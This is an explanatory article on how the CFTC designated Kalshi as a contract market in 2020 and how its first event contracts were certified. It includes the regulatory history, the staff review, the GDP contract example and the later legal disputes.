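# Kalshi's 2020 designation as a contract market and its first event contracts

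## Event contracts and US law before Kalshi

In November 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, announced that it had designated KalshiEX LLC, a San Francisco company, as a contract market. The designation allowed Kalshi to run a commercial exchange where the public could trade on whether stated events would happen, without the caps of a few hundred dollars that applied to university-run election markets. Licensed exchanges had listed few such contracts before. In *Event Contracts* (2024), a proposed rule it has since withdrawn, the CFTC counted an average of about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and 131 in 2021, the year Kalshi opened.

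An event contract is a derivative whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens, or on the value of a published figure. Most are binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. For example, a contract might pay $1 if next month's official report shows inflation above 3 per cent. A trader who buys the "yes" side for 30 cents gains 70 cents if it does and loses the 30 cents otherwise. The trader on the other side puts up the remaining 70 cents and gains 30 cents if the report shows inflation of 3 per cent or less.

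The price also serves as a forecast. Someone who puts the chance of the event at *p* expects the contract to pay *p* dollars on average, so buying at 30 cents makes sense only if *p* is above 0.3, and selling only if it is below. As people trade on their differing views, the price moves towards a level at which buying and selling balance, and an onlooker can read 30 cents as a chance of about 30 per cent. In GlobeNewswire's *Innovative Political Prediction Market Launches Today* (2014), the promoters of PredictIt, a political market that opened that year, translated a price of 74 cents for Hillary Clinton as Democratic nominee into a 74 per cent likelihood. Such readings are only rough, because fees, money tied up until settlement and traders' appetite for risk all move the price away from traders' estimates, and in a thin market one trader can move it alone.

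### The licence and the core principles

US law requires futures to trade on a designated contract market (DCM), an exchange that the CFTC has licensed to offer futures, options and swaps to the general public. Since 2010 the same rule has applied to swaps offered to anyone outside a class made up mostly of institutions. The legal definition of a swap includes payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", which is broad enough to cover most event contracts. Companies that operated without a licence risked legal action. Powell (2015), in *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction*, reported a federal court's ruling against two Irish companies that had run an online event market. The judge held that their contracts were commodity options under the CFTC's authority, and that one company had breached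 a 2005 order against taking orders from US residents.

To gain and keep its licence, a DCM must meet the core principles, 23 standards in the Commodity Exchange Act. The exchange can largely choose how to meet them. Core Principle 3 matters most for event contracts because it allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For an event contract, this means considering whether a trader could bring about the event or tamper with the figure that settles the contract. Core Principle 2 requires the exchange to enforce its rules and contract terms, and Core Principle 4 requires it to monitor trading for manipulation and disruption of settlement. Other principles cover position limits, conflicts of interest and record-keeping.

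The Commission has little freedom to turn away an applicant that meets these standards. In the CFTC's *Designation Memorandum* (2004) on HedgeStreet, an earlier applicant, staff advised the commissioners that the Act required them to grant designation if they found that the applicant met its requirements. Applicants did not have to show which contracts they meant to list, and a commissioner who objected to event contracts as such had to do so outside the designation decision.

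### From prior approval to self-certification

Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval before listing a new futures contract, and had to show that the contract would not be "contrary to the public interest". The agency interpreted this as an economic purpose test, under which businesses should be able to use the contract for hedging or use its price as a guide in their own dealings. According to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the Commission never prohibited a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose, and in the 1980s and 1990s it approved futures on consumer prices, catastrophe insurance, barge freight rates and temperatures.

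The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 repealed the requirement and replaced it with self-certification, by which an exchange declares that a new contract complies with the law, notifies the CFTC at least one business day ahead, and lists it without prior approval. HedgeStreet (2004), for example, submitted the terms of new heating oil and propane contracts on a Friday in November and put them into effect the following Monday. According to the CFTC memorandum, exchanges filed 348 new products in fiscal year 2003, compared with a previous record of 92 in 1996.

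### The special rule and Regulation 40.11

Congress gave the CFTC back some control in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. Section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, known as the special rule, lets the Commission prohibit an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, if the contract involves:

- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law;
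- terrorism;
- assassination;
- war;
- gaming;
- other similar activity that the Commission has by rule found contrary to the public interest.

The Commission "may determine" that a contract in one of these categories is against the public interest, and the contract is banned only if it does. Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Proposed Rulemaking*, noted that the Commission may therefore also find that such a contract is not against the public interest. She also pointed out that weather is not on the list, so the special rule gives the CFTC no power over a weather contract, no matter how little use the commissioners see in it.

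Congress left "contrary to the public interest" undefined, and the only legislative history is a short discussion on the Senate floor. Senator Blanche Lincoln, an author of the provision, said it should stop people from profiting from "devastating events" and from gambling through futures markets, and named the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby as events people could gamble on this way. In 2012 the CFTC inferred from this discussion that Congress wanted to restore the old economic purpose test. By 2026 it had come to think this inference was wrong, because Congress knew of the test and did not write it into the provision. The later view fits the text better, but the earlier one was still in effect in 2020, and a new exchange had to take it into account.

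The CFTC adopted Regulation 40.11 in July 2011 to implement the special rule, and worded it more strictly than the statute. Under the regulation, an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity, and this prohibition does not mention a public-interest finding. The regulation also sets up a 90-day review for doubtful contracts. The Commission must ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, and must approve or disapprove the contract at the end. The CFTC has since maintained that it always treated the regulation as a framework for case-by-case review, because a flat ban would conflict with the word "may" in the statute. The CFTC agreed in 2011 that "gaming" needed defining but did not define it, and the missing definition later became the main ground of dispute.

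### Earlier routes to a lawful market

The oldest route was to operate without a licence. In December 1991, economists at the University of Iowa asked whether they needed CFTC designation to run a market on the 1992 presidential election, which would test whether markets predict elections better than polls do. CFTC staff replied in 1992 with a no-action letter, a statement that they would not recommend enforcement so long as the facts stayed as described. The market was to have fewer than 1,000 traders, each staking at most $500 (most put in no more than $25), and the four professors in charge would take no pay and do no advertising. Staff issued a broader letter in 1993, but it did not rule that such markets were lawful. The CFTC wrote in its 2008 *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* that staff had given the relief "without asserting jurisdiction".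 The relief allowed Iowa to run a small experiment, but nobody could build a business on the same terms.

HedgeStreet first applied for a full licence in March 2001 and resubmitted its papers several times. On 18 February 2004 the CFTC designated it as both a contract market and a clearinghouse, the body that holds traders' money and guarantees payment. Its product was a $10 bundle of two binary options. For an index with a threshold of 100, one option paid $10 if the index ended above 100, and the other paid $10 if it ended at 100 or below. One of the two had to pay, so the buyer's $10 covered every outcome and no trader could run up a debt. Members could then sell either option to one another.

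Chicago's two big futures exchanges opposed the application, partly because HedgeStreet had not disclosed what it would list. Staff answered that the law did not require it to, and that five of the seven exchanges designated since the 2000 act had not done so either. Staff also knew what kind of contracts HedgeStreet planned, as the CFTC memorandum compares them to those of "event markets" and records the exchange's statement that it would not list contracts on terrorism or sporting results. HedgeStreet later offered contracts on corporate mergers, weather and economic indicators. Its traders had to deal directly, without brokers, and pay in full. According to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Markets (DCM)* register, HedgeStreet became the North American Derivatives Exchange, or Nadex, in 2009 and won permission to take orders through brokers in 2010.

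In April 2010 the CFTC designated Media Derivatives as a contract market. The company wanted to list contracts on opening-weekend box-office receipts, and it was designated only after agreeing to submit such contracts for approval instead of certifying them itself. Sommers (2010) explained in *Statement of Commissioner Jill E. Sommers* that the commissioners had put the same condition on a second applicant, Cantor Futures Exchange, because they were concerned about the nature of the contracts. In June the commissioners approved both companies' products. In the Media Derivatives decision, they addressed manipulation by arguing that an independent firm would collect the receipts, studios trading on their own films would need internal firewalls, and studio staff who compiled the figures could not trade. Chilton (2010), in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton on MDEX Application*, was not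 persuaded, because he thought studios would have "a heavy hand in controlling the box office".

Senator Lincoln added a ban on film futures to a draft derivatives bill on the day Media Derivatives won its licence, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Will the Cftc Allow the Newly Approved Box Office Futures Exchange*. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed a month after the first approval, excluded box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, and the Media Derivatives contracts never traded.

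In December 2011 Nadex certified 14 binary contracts on elections, four on which party would hold the House and the Senate and ten on individual candidates for president. The CFTC prohibited them all on 2 April 2012. The commissioners reasoned that trading on an election resembles betting on a contest and so involves gaming, that the economic effects of an election are too unpredictable for the contracts to serve as a hedge, and that the trading could harm the integrity of elections. This was the first use of the special rule, and the only one before 2023.

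A political market could still open on terms like Iowa's, and PredictIt did so two years later. Its sponsor, Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, asked to run a somewhat larger market than Iowa's, and the CFTC (2014) allowed it in a staff letter that October. Each trader could stake up to $850 in any one contract, a cap based on Iowa's 1992 limit of $500, which came to $844.99 after inflation. Each contract could have at most 5,000 traders, which limited its total stakes to $4.25 million. The university could charge only enough to cover its costs. It could list at most five contracts on economic indicators at a time, and only people at participating universities could trade them. Staff distinguished the plan from Nadex's on the grounds that the university made no claim about hedging, sought no profit, and worked on too small a scale to threaten an election. They could change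 or end the relief at any time.

### Two claims about the record

The CFTC had allowed some event markets long before it licensed Kalshi in 2020. It had licensed HedgeStreet 16 years earlier and approved box-office contracts, which Congress then banned. Even under its old approval regime, it had let the Chicago Board of Trade list binary options that paid $10,000 if insurance losses from a single storm or earthquake passed a set level. Its one refusal was of a commercial market in elections, and until 2020 the lawful political markets were small academic ones. The claim sometimes made that the CFTC had always refused event markets before Kalshi is therefore accurate for politics, but not for the economic and weather events with which Kalshi planned to start.

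The other claim is that Kalshi was the first regulated prediction market. According to the CFTC, HedgeStreet was first, in 2004. Kalshi made a narrower claim in its announcement, calling itself "the first regulated financial exchange dedicated to trading event contracts", and the company profile in the Kalshi press release limited this further to contracts on "economically significant events". But in 2024 the CFTC described HedgeStreet in nearly the same words, as "the first contract market dedicated to trading event contracts".

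Kalshi's best defence depends on what counts as an event. HedgeStreet also sold contracts on fuel prices and later, as Nadex, on currencies, stock indices and commodity prices. Many people would call these ordinary short-term options with a fixed payout. If they do not count as event contracts, HedgeStreet was never wholly "dedicated" to events, and Kalshi may well have been the first exchange that was. However, the regulator does count them, and HedgeStreet's contracts on mergers, weather and economic data would qualify under either definition.

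## How Kalshi obtained its designation

Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, the founders of Kalshi, met as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In May 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek traced the idea for the company partly to Mansour's internship at Goldman Sachs, which sold clients complicated combinations of shares and derivatives as protection against Britain leaving the European Union. The two thought that a contract on Brexit itself would offer better protection. In October 2018 they won a $150,000 investment and a place at Y Combinator, a three-month programme for start-ups. They approached the CFTC in spring 2019 and received their licence about 18 months later.

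### The choice of a full licence

While at Y Combinator, the founders cold-called 60 lawyers they found on Google, and all 60 told them to give up. They eventually found Jeff Bandman, a former CFTC official who thought the regulatory climate was changing and agreed to help them deal with the agency.

Kalshi's founders could have sought a no-action letter, as PredictIt had, but that would have limited them to a small non-profit market, which would be no use to a company hedging against Brexit. They could also have opened abroad, but in Cheeky Pint's *Creating prediction markets (and suing the CFTC)*, a 2026 interview, Mansour recalled that they were "not very excited about this idea of building something offshore". Their choice had succeeded by then, which may have affected his memory, but they also had a commercial reason to seek approval at the time. Alfred Lin of the venture capital firm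 Sequoia had told them to come back once they had it. Within weeks of getting regulatory approval, they raised $30 million in a round led by Sequoia.

Other companies operated without permission. Polymarket let customers bet hundreds of thousands of dollars anonymously in cryptocurrency, and Augur, a system for private wagers on a blockchain, could not stop its users from betting on assassinations. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, these markets strengthened Kalshi's case because its founders could present their company as the one following the rules.

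### The application and the 180-day limit

The founders formed KalshiEX LLC, the company that would hold the licence, on 10 December 2019. Mansour signed Kalshi's *Form DCM*, the standard application, on 27 December. The CFTC's *Order of Designation* dates Kalshi's submissions from 30 December 2019 to 17 September 2020.

Section 6(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act gives the Commission 180 days from filing to approve or deny an application. If the Commission notifies the applicant that the application is materially incomplete and specifies what is missing, the 180-day period pauses until the applicant resubmits the application. Under CFTC Regulation 38.3, the director of the Division of Market Oversight (DMO), the staff division that reviews exchange applications, can give this notice without a vote of the commissioners.

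Counted from 30 December, the 180-day review period would have ended on 27 June 2020. The order came on 3 November, after 309 days, but the count was paused for part of that time. On 16 June, Lave (2020), an associate director in DMO, told Kalshi that it would have to document its financial resources "once the stay is lifted". The message is in *Kalshi DCM Application*, a set of partly redacted emails that the CFTC released. Kalshi's finances were evidently one of the unresolved issues, but the legible text does not give the reason for the pause or its length.

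### What staff examined

Lave and other CFTC staff put 82 numbered questions and requests to Kalshi in six rounds.

| Sent in 2020 | Items | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 32 | Rulebook, market surveillance, discipline, governance, finances |
| 25 February | 13 | Settlement and custody of members' money |
| 28 February | 13 | Technology, security testing, staffing |
| 16 March | 13 | Suppliers, information security, recovery tests, pandemic plan |
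| 30 March | 4 | Covid-19 relief, price adjustments, disciplinary rules |
| 16 June | 7 | Audit trail, record-keeping, hearings, financial resources |

In many of the first 32 items, CFTC staff asked Kalshi to add standard duties to its rulebook, such as bans on wash trading (trading with oneself to feign activity) and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order). In others, they objected that Kalshi's draft rules let it cancel a mistaken trade only if all parties reported the error, since one party's mistake could also disrupt the market. They asked how Kalshi would keep confidential exchange data from an affiliated company that was to act as a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell). They also required the exchange company itself, not its parent, to hold liquid assets worth more than six months' operating costs, and asked for a bank screenshot as proof. The founders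 therefore had to show the CFTC this money before they had the approval that Sequoia was waiting for.

The second round was mostly about who would hold traders' cash. Kalshi's draft rules allowed it to take money out of members' accounts, even though the clearinghouse would carry those accounts. Staff called the arrangement unusual and asked what would prevent a shortfall. In the technical rounds, they asked for the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, and for evidence of how many orders the trading engine could handle. They also asked how such a small company would separate duties among its employees. Finally, Kalshi had to demonstrate its order book and surveillance system to staff.

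CFTC staff did not ask, in any of the legible questions, which events Kalshi meant to list. This matches Bloomberg Businessweek's account, in which the CFTC took up specific markets only after approval, when Kalshi sent a list of 30 proposed contracts in March 2021. The law did not require Kalshi to disclose its contracts before approval, just as it had not required HedgeStreet to. Staff did know what kind of exchange they were reviewing, and senior officials had raised the danger of traders interfering with events.

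Kalshi has stated that the CFTC reviewed its framework for vetting contracts as part of the application. The two accounts are compatible, because staff could have reviewed a general procedure for choosing contracts without seeing a list of contracts. A request in the first round suggests that they did. Staff asked Kalshi to add a provision to its compliance manual or another document under the regulation on contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, but the CFTC blacked out what the provision was to say. The framework was in use by 2023, as Kalshi's *Index of Confidential Appendices* for a later filing lists an appendix on one contract's compliance with it. Even if staff approved the framework in 2020, they had not approved any contract that Kalshi later vetted under it.

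### The commissioners' decision

People who took part in the review told Bloomberg Businessweek anonymously that some experienced DMO officials regarded Kalshi as a bigger version of something the agency had already rejected for good reason. But the officials' task was to check the application against the 23 core principles. "Once they check all of the boxes, they're in," one of the sources said. The CFTC declined to comment. The emails support what the sources said about how narrow the review was, but only the sources' accounts support the claim that staff had doubts.

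For more than a year, the founders and Bandman answered the staff's questions and lobbied the five commissioners over Zoom, using scripts the founders had memorised. Three of the commissioners were Republicans, whom Bloomberg Businessweek described as ideologically inclined to favour new markets. The commissioners voted unanimously to approve the designation, and the chairman, Heath Tarbert, called the founders with the news on 3 November 2020, the day of the presidential election. Brian Quintenz, one of the Republican commissioners, joined Kalshi's board after leaving the agency.

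The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge because the commissioners had little legal ground for refusing an applicant that met the core principles. They could have required Kalshi to submit its contracts for approval, as the Commission had required of Media Derivatives and Cantor in 2010, but did not.

### The three conditions and the ban on brokers

Kalshi's chief regulatory officer reproduced the conditions of the order in full when the company asked to change it: Mishory (2023), in *Petition for Modification of Order of Designation*. They were:

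1. Kalshi must comply with all the representations and submissions it made in support of its application.
2. Kalshi must comply with the Commodity Exchange Act and with all CFTC regulations for contract markets, including later changes to them.
3. Kalshi may not let any futures commission merchant (FCM), a broker that carries customers' derivatives accounts, handle trades or carry accounts for customers on the exchange unless the Commission first amends the order.

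The first condition turned Kalshi's promises into obligations. If the vetting framework was part of the application, Kalshi was bound to follow it.

The ban on brokers matched Kalshi's own plan. Its draft rules already required each member to certify that it would trade only for itself, and in the first round staff had asked Kalshi to confirm that it did not allow trading through intermediaries. Members would open accounts directly with Kalshi and pay in full for their purchases, much as HedgeStreet's members had. This kept the exchange simple, but Kalshi could not draw on the customers of existing brokers. In 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Kalshi hoped for a partnership with a large brokerage, and noted that Sequoia was also a major investor in Robinhood, which had 22 million customers.

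Kalshi petitioned to remove the ban in November 2023. Mishory argued that brokers would make the market more liquid, that many potential members already had a broker they knew, and that rival exchanges could use brokers. The company filed eleven revised exhibits to show how it would meet the rules for trading through brokers, and kept adding material until December 2024. On 17 January 2025 the Commission granted the request in its *Amended Order of Designation*. The order kept the first two conditions and added a reminder that Kalshi must promptly correct any information in its application that becomes inaccurate.

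### Clearing and the April 2021 letter

In November 2020 Kalshi still could not open because the CFTC had licensed it only as an exchange. It needed a separate clearinghouse and chose LedgerX, which was already registered with the CFTC.

Kalshi also had a problem with reporting because its binary options counted as swaps. CFTC rules require exchanges and clearinghouses to report every swap to a swap data repository, a central database of trades, and the cost can be out of proportion to contracts worth a dollar or less. In *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), the law firm Dechert cited an exchange and its clearinghouse that put the reporting fees at about twenty times what the exchange charged per trade.

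On 4 December 2020, Kalshi and LedgerX asked for relief from some reporting requirements. After several sets of questions, three CFTC divisions granted it on 22 April 2021 in Staff Letter 21-11, which was modelled on two letters from 2017. Staff agreed not to recommend enforcement action over the missing reports as long as the companies met seven conditions (CFTC, 2021). Every position had to be fully collateralised, which means the clearinghouse always holds enough to cover the most either side can lose. All trades had to clear through LedgerX, and no trader could clear through a third party. Kalshi had to publish the time, contract, quantity and price of each trade promptly on its website and send fuller data to the CFTC. The two companies had to meet all their other reporting and record-keeping duties, and open the records to the CFTC, the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange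 Commission and banking regulators on request.

In the letter granting Kalshi relief from swap reporting, staff wrote that they were reaching no conclusion about the legality of its options. They added in a footnote that the letter did not address whether any of the options complied with the special rule or Regulation 40.11. Kalshi therefore had a licence but no official view on whether a given contract was contrary to the public interest.

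Staff had to revise the arrangement as Kalshi changed. According to Dechert, they extended it in 2024 to Kalshi Klear, the company's own clearinghouse, and in 2025 allowed clearing through third parties. *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff issued a single letter on 13 May 2026 for all exchanges and clearinghouses with such relief. The letter applies the same terms to all of them, and they no longer need a new one each time they change their rulebooks.

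### What the licence was worth

As a designated contract market, Kalshi could lawfully offer event contracts. Steptoe's *Event Contract Reviews (CFTC Rule 40.11)* lists examples, including contracts on whether US economic growth would exceed 4.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2021 and whether monthly inflation would reach 0.4 per cent. In January 2022, about half a year after Kalshi opened, the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for running an unlicensed market. The settlement also required Polymarket to keep out US customers.

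In August 2022, CFTC staff withdrew the letter under which PredictIt operated. The market survived only because a lawsuit led a court to block the withdrawal. A designated exchange is much more secure, since the Commission, not its staff, has the power to suspend or revoke its licence.

Both companies later moved to licensed exchanges. Polymarket bought QCX for $112 million in 2025. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that Polymarket had avoided the scrutiny an application normally brings. QCX had been reviewed, but under its previous owners. The price is a rough guide to what a licence had come to be worth, although the purchase also included a clearinghouse. By December 2025 PredictIt's operator also had a licensed exchange, Aristotle Exchange, and Dechert recorded reporting relief for it that month. In 2026, DeFi Rate's *17 DCM Filings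 Signal Faster CFTC Approvals, Swelling Prediction Market Pipeline* listed ten more applications as pending.

The designation also became Kalshi's main defence against state gambling law. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on designated contract markets, and Kalshi argues that states therefore cannot apply their gambling laws to its contracts, including those on sport. The CFTC sides with Kalshi, and cited both this provision and the 2020 designation when it ordered the company to complete disputed trades in a case arising from Michigan (CFTC, 2026). The federal appeals courts are split, with the Third Circuit siding with Kalshi in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*) and the Ninth Circuit later ruling the other way. In late October, a day after the CFTC sued to stop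 Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, the state charged the company and both founders with felonies (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). Thirty-nine states have urged the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case against Kalshi, but as of early December 2026 the Court had not decided whether to do so.

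## How the first contracts were written and certified

The licence allowed Kalshi to open an exchange, but it still had to file each contract with the CFTC before listing it. The company self-certified its first contracts. Exchanges typically prefer this to asking for approval, according to the CFTC's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024).

### What Regulation 40.2 required

Regulation 40.2 lays down the procedure. Under the version that applied in 2021, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Listing products for trading by certification* (2013), an exchange had to send the CFTC:

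- a cover sheet and the intended listing date;
- the product's rules, including all its terms and conditions;
- a certification that the product complied with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations;
- a concise explanation and analysis of the product and its compliance, with supporting documents or citations to data;
- a certification that the exchange had posted the filing on its own website, plus a request for confidential treatment if it wanted to keep parts private.

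The CFTC had to receive the exchange's full submission by the open of business on the business day before listing. Staff could ask for more evidence before or after trading began, but the exchange could list a contract without waiting for them to read the submission.

Most of Kalshi's early contracts have the status "Certified" in the CFTC's online record of exchange products. This means only that Kalshi had declared them lawful. Approval is a separate procedure under Regulation 40.3, in which an exchange asks the Commission to decide, as Media Derivatives had to do for its film contracts in 2010. A certified contract has the same status whether staff studied it closely or hardly at all. The declaration still matters somewhat, because the Commission can bring proceedings against an exchange for a false certification.

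### The GDP contract

Kalshi's *US Gross Domestic Product Contract* (2021) is one of its first filings. The letter to the CFTC is dated 29 June 2021, and trading was to begin at 10 a.m. the next day. In the public part, Kalshi argues briefly that traders could use the contract to hedge against changes in the economy, because economic growth moves with incomes, profits and tax revenue. Its fuller arguments on hedging, the data source and compliance with the core principles are in three confidential appendices, which were available to CFTC staff but not to traders.

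The contract's outcome depended on whether real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation, grew by more than a stated percentage in a given quarter. Kalshi determined this from the advance estimate by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. The BEA publishes that estimate about a month after the quarter ends and revises it as fuller data come in. Kalshi used the figure as it stood at 6 p.m. Eastern time on the day of release and ignored anything published later.

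Kalshi also had to specify which growth rate it meant. It chose the seasonally adjusted annualised rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. An annualised rate of 6.5 per cent means growth of about 1.6 per cent over the quarter, so without this definition traders could have disputed the outcome at many thresholds.

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at 40 cents on growth above 6.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2021. Each contract pays $1 if growth exceeds 6.5 per cent and nothing otherwise. The buyer pays $4,000, and the traders on the other side put up $6,000. Before fees, the buyer stands to gain $6,000 or lose $4,000. Prices could move in one-cent steps between 1 and 99 cents, and each step would change the value of this position by $100. The buyer could sell until 7 p.m. on 28 July, the evening before the release. Kalshi closed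 trading early so that nobody could trade on the published figure.

On 29 July the BEA published an advance estimate of exactly 6.5 per cent. The contract paid only if growth was above 6.5 per cent, so the buyer lost the $4,000. A contract with a threshold of 6.4 per cent, or one worded "at least 6.5 per cent", would have paid $10,000. The BEA raised its estimate to 6.6 per cent in August and 6.7 per cent in September, too late to affect the payout.

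A business that had bought the contract as a hedge would have received nothing, even though the BEA's revised figures showed that growth had passed the threshold. Kalshi could have waited for a later estimate, but then traders' money would have stayed locked up for months, and the BEA goes on revising its figures for years. Using the advance estimate made settlement quick and definite, but the outcome could differ somewhat from the economic conditions a business faced.

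The position limit, which Kalshi set at a maximum loss of $25,000 per member, was a bigger obstacle to hedging. A member paying 40 cents per contract could buy 62,500 contracts and gain up to $37,500. That gain might help a small shop through a bad quarter, but it is trivial next to what a large company could lose in a recession.

Kalshi kept some discretion over the result. It could review the outcome before paying. If something undermined the reliability of the BEA's data, it could also name a new source and change the terms after trading had begun. The new source had to be "objective and verifiable".

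### One filing, many contracts

The GDP filing was a template, with blanks in its title for the direction and percentage of the change and another in its terms for the quarter. Thresholds could run from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of 0.1, which makes 501 levels, or 1,002 possible contracts a quarter counting both increases and decreases. Kalshi could list any of these, and add new quarters, without certifying again.

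Prices at several thresholds also give a fuller forecast than a single price. If "above 6 per cent" trades at 55 cents and "above 6.5 per cent" at 40 cents, the difference implies about a 15 per cent chance that growth will be above 6 per cent but no higher than 6.5.

A template like this loses little scrutiny, because the same estimate from the same agency settles every version. By April 2022 some of Kalshi's templates were more flexible. One allowed contracts on whether the president's approval rating would be above, below or between chosen levels on a chosen date, though it still named a single source, the polling website FiveThirtyEight. A template becomes a problem when filling in a blank changes who supplies the result or how easily someone could tamper with it.

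CFTC staff objected to such filings in Staff Letter 26-22 of 24 July 2026, according to Unchained's *CFTC Warns Exchanges Against Template-Style Self-Certifications for Event Contracts*. In an advisory that March, they had already told exchanges to avoid overly broad specifications and to identify their data sources, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts* (2026), a summary of the July letter by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that staff had seen exchanges combine variations with different settlement sources or methods in one certification, which left staff unable to assess the risk of manipulation for each source. Their examples were contracts on World Cup and Major League Soccer matches.

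Staff told exchanges to seek approval for such a series or to certify it as a class. Class certification was already available in 2021. An exchange must first certify a specific contract or get it approved, and later contracts must use an identical source, formula and method. The exchange then does not have to write a new explanation and analysis for them. The rule for ordinary filings has since become stricter. The eCFR's current *Listing products for trading by certification* requires an explanation that is "complete with respect to the product's terms and conditions", while the earlier version required only a concise one.

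The source and method in Kalshi's GDP template never vary, so the template does not raise the problem that worried staff in 2026. But Kalshi filed it without first certifying a specific contract. Under the advisory, Kalshi would probably have to certify one contract first and then certify the rest as a class.

### What Kalshi listed in its first year

The CFTC's record has 32 Kalshi entries from 30 June to 17 August 2021. All were certified, and a few are new versions of earlier contracts. The table gives examples from these weeks and later filings up to May 2022. The GDP date is the one on Kalshi's letter, and the other dates come from the CFTC's record.

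| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Economic data | GDP (29 June 2021), Federal Reserve target rate (30 June), unemployment rate (2 July), jobless claims (14 July), 30-year mortgage rate (20 July), gas prices (28 July), recession (4 August) |
| Weather and climate | Global average temperature (30 June 2021), New York high temperature (15 July), New York precipitation (29 July), hurricanes (11 August), New York snowfall and minimum temperature (5 November) |
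| Covid-19 | Vaccination rate (6 July 2021), indoor dining in New York (7 July), new cases (22 July), New York mask mandate (30 July), a variant's share of US cases (15 November), cases in China (20 April 2022) |
| Legislation and confirmations | Corporate income tax (23 July 2021), infrastructure bill (28 July), filibuster (10 November), Jerome Powell as Federal Reserve chair (23 November), aid fund for restaurants (14 April 2022), Jaime Lizarraga to the Securities and Exchange Commission (3 May 2022) |
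| Albums and awards | Billie Eilish's *Happier Than Ever* (2 July 2021), Kanye West's *Donda* (22 July and 2 August), Grammys (22 November) |

The economic contracts had the most reliable data. Government agencies publish figures such as the unemployment rate on a fixed calendar, using publicly available methods. Some contracts also matched a specific business risk. A mortgage broker could hedge against rising mortgage rates, for example, or a delivery firm against rising fuel prices. Contracts on GDP and unemployment are less precise hedges, because a company can lose customers while the economy is growing.

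Weather contracts have more obvious users. A snow-clearing firm earns little in a mild winter, and an outdoor venue loses money when it rains. Instruments record the result, and traders cannot change the weather. The main weakness is location. A contract on New York City is little use to a firm in Buffalo, and a hurricane contract may pay a holder whose property is untouched but fail to cover another holder's loss. Kalshi certified two more weather contracts that winter. The first, in December 2021, was on New York snow (CFTC, *Designated Contract Market Products*, 2021). The second, in February 2022, was on whether a year would be the hottest on record (CFTC, *Designated Contract Market Products*, 2022). Climate agencies measure global temperature carefully, but few businesses have income that depends on one year's average.

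New York's rules on indoor dining directly affected restaurants, and the number of Covid-19 cases directly affected hotels and airlines. The data for these contracts were weaker. Case counts depend on how many people take tests and how quickly authorities report the results, and traders in the contract on China had no independent way to check the official count. The problem with contracts on city rules was that officials know their decisions before the public does. CFTC staff also objected to some Covid-19 contracts.

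Public records leave little doubt about whether a bill passed or the Senate confirmed a nominee. Companies could hedge against a higher corporate tax rate, and restaurants waiting for federal aid could hedge with the contract on their fund. In November 2021, Kalshi certified a contract on the confirmation of Nicholas Burns as ambassador to China, though it is harder to see who would need protection against that. That month it also certified one on whether Senator Joe Manchin would leave the Democratic leadership, which Manchin could decide alone. A position limit reduces what an insider can earn from such a contract but doesn't remove the insider's advantage.

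Contracts on albums and awards were the least useful for hedging. Record companies and concert promoters have a financial stake in an album's sales, but they can also influence them. Private firms compile the sales figures, and the artist may control the release date: West postponed *Donda* several times before releasing it at the end of August 2021. The Grammys contract, to which CFTC staff also objected, had a clear official result, but the people who count the votes learn it before anyone else.

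In April 2022 Kalshi added contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 stock indices and on the dollar's exchange rates with the yen and the pound. The CFTC classed these as financial instruments, not events. Nadex had long sold similar options, so if such products mean that HedgeStreet was not an exchange "dedicated" to event contracts, Kalshi met that description for less than a year.

### The scale of trading and Kalshi's own trading arm

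Kalshi's 32 entries in seven weeks help explain why the number of new event contracts jumped to 131 in 2021. Behnam (2024) noted in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam Regarding Proposed Event Contracts Rulemaking* that this was more than in the previous 15 years combined. Other exchanges also contributed, including Nadex, which certified 11 binary options on economic data, from corn yields to new home sales, on 26 November 2021. The CFTC recorded these 11 as a single entry.

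Counts of filings are only a rough measure of activity, because one template can produce hundreds of contracts and a revised contract can appear twice. In May 2022 Kalshi had 75 markets, and about 2 million contracts changed hands each week. Each contract pays at most $1, so the contracts traded in a week could pay out at most about $2 million. In 2025, trading on all CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion, or roughly $480 million a week.

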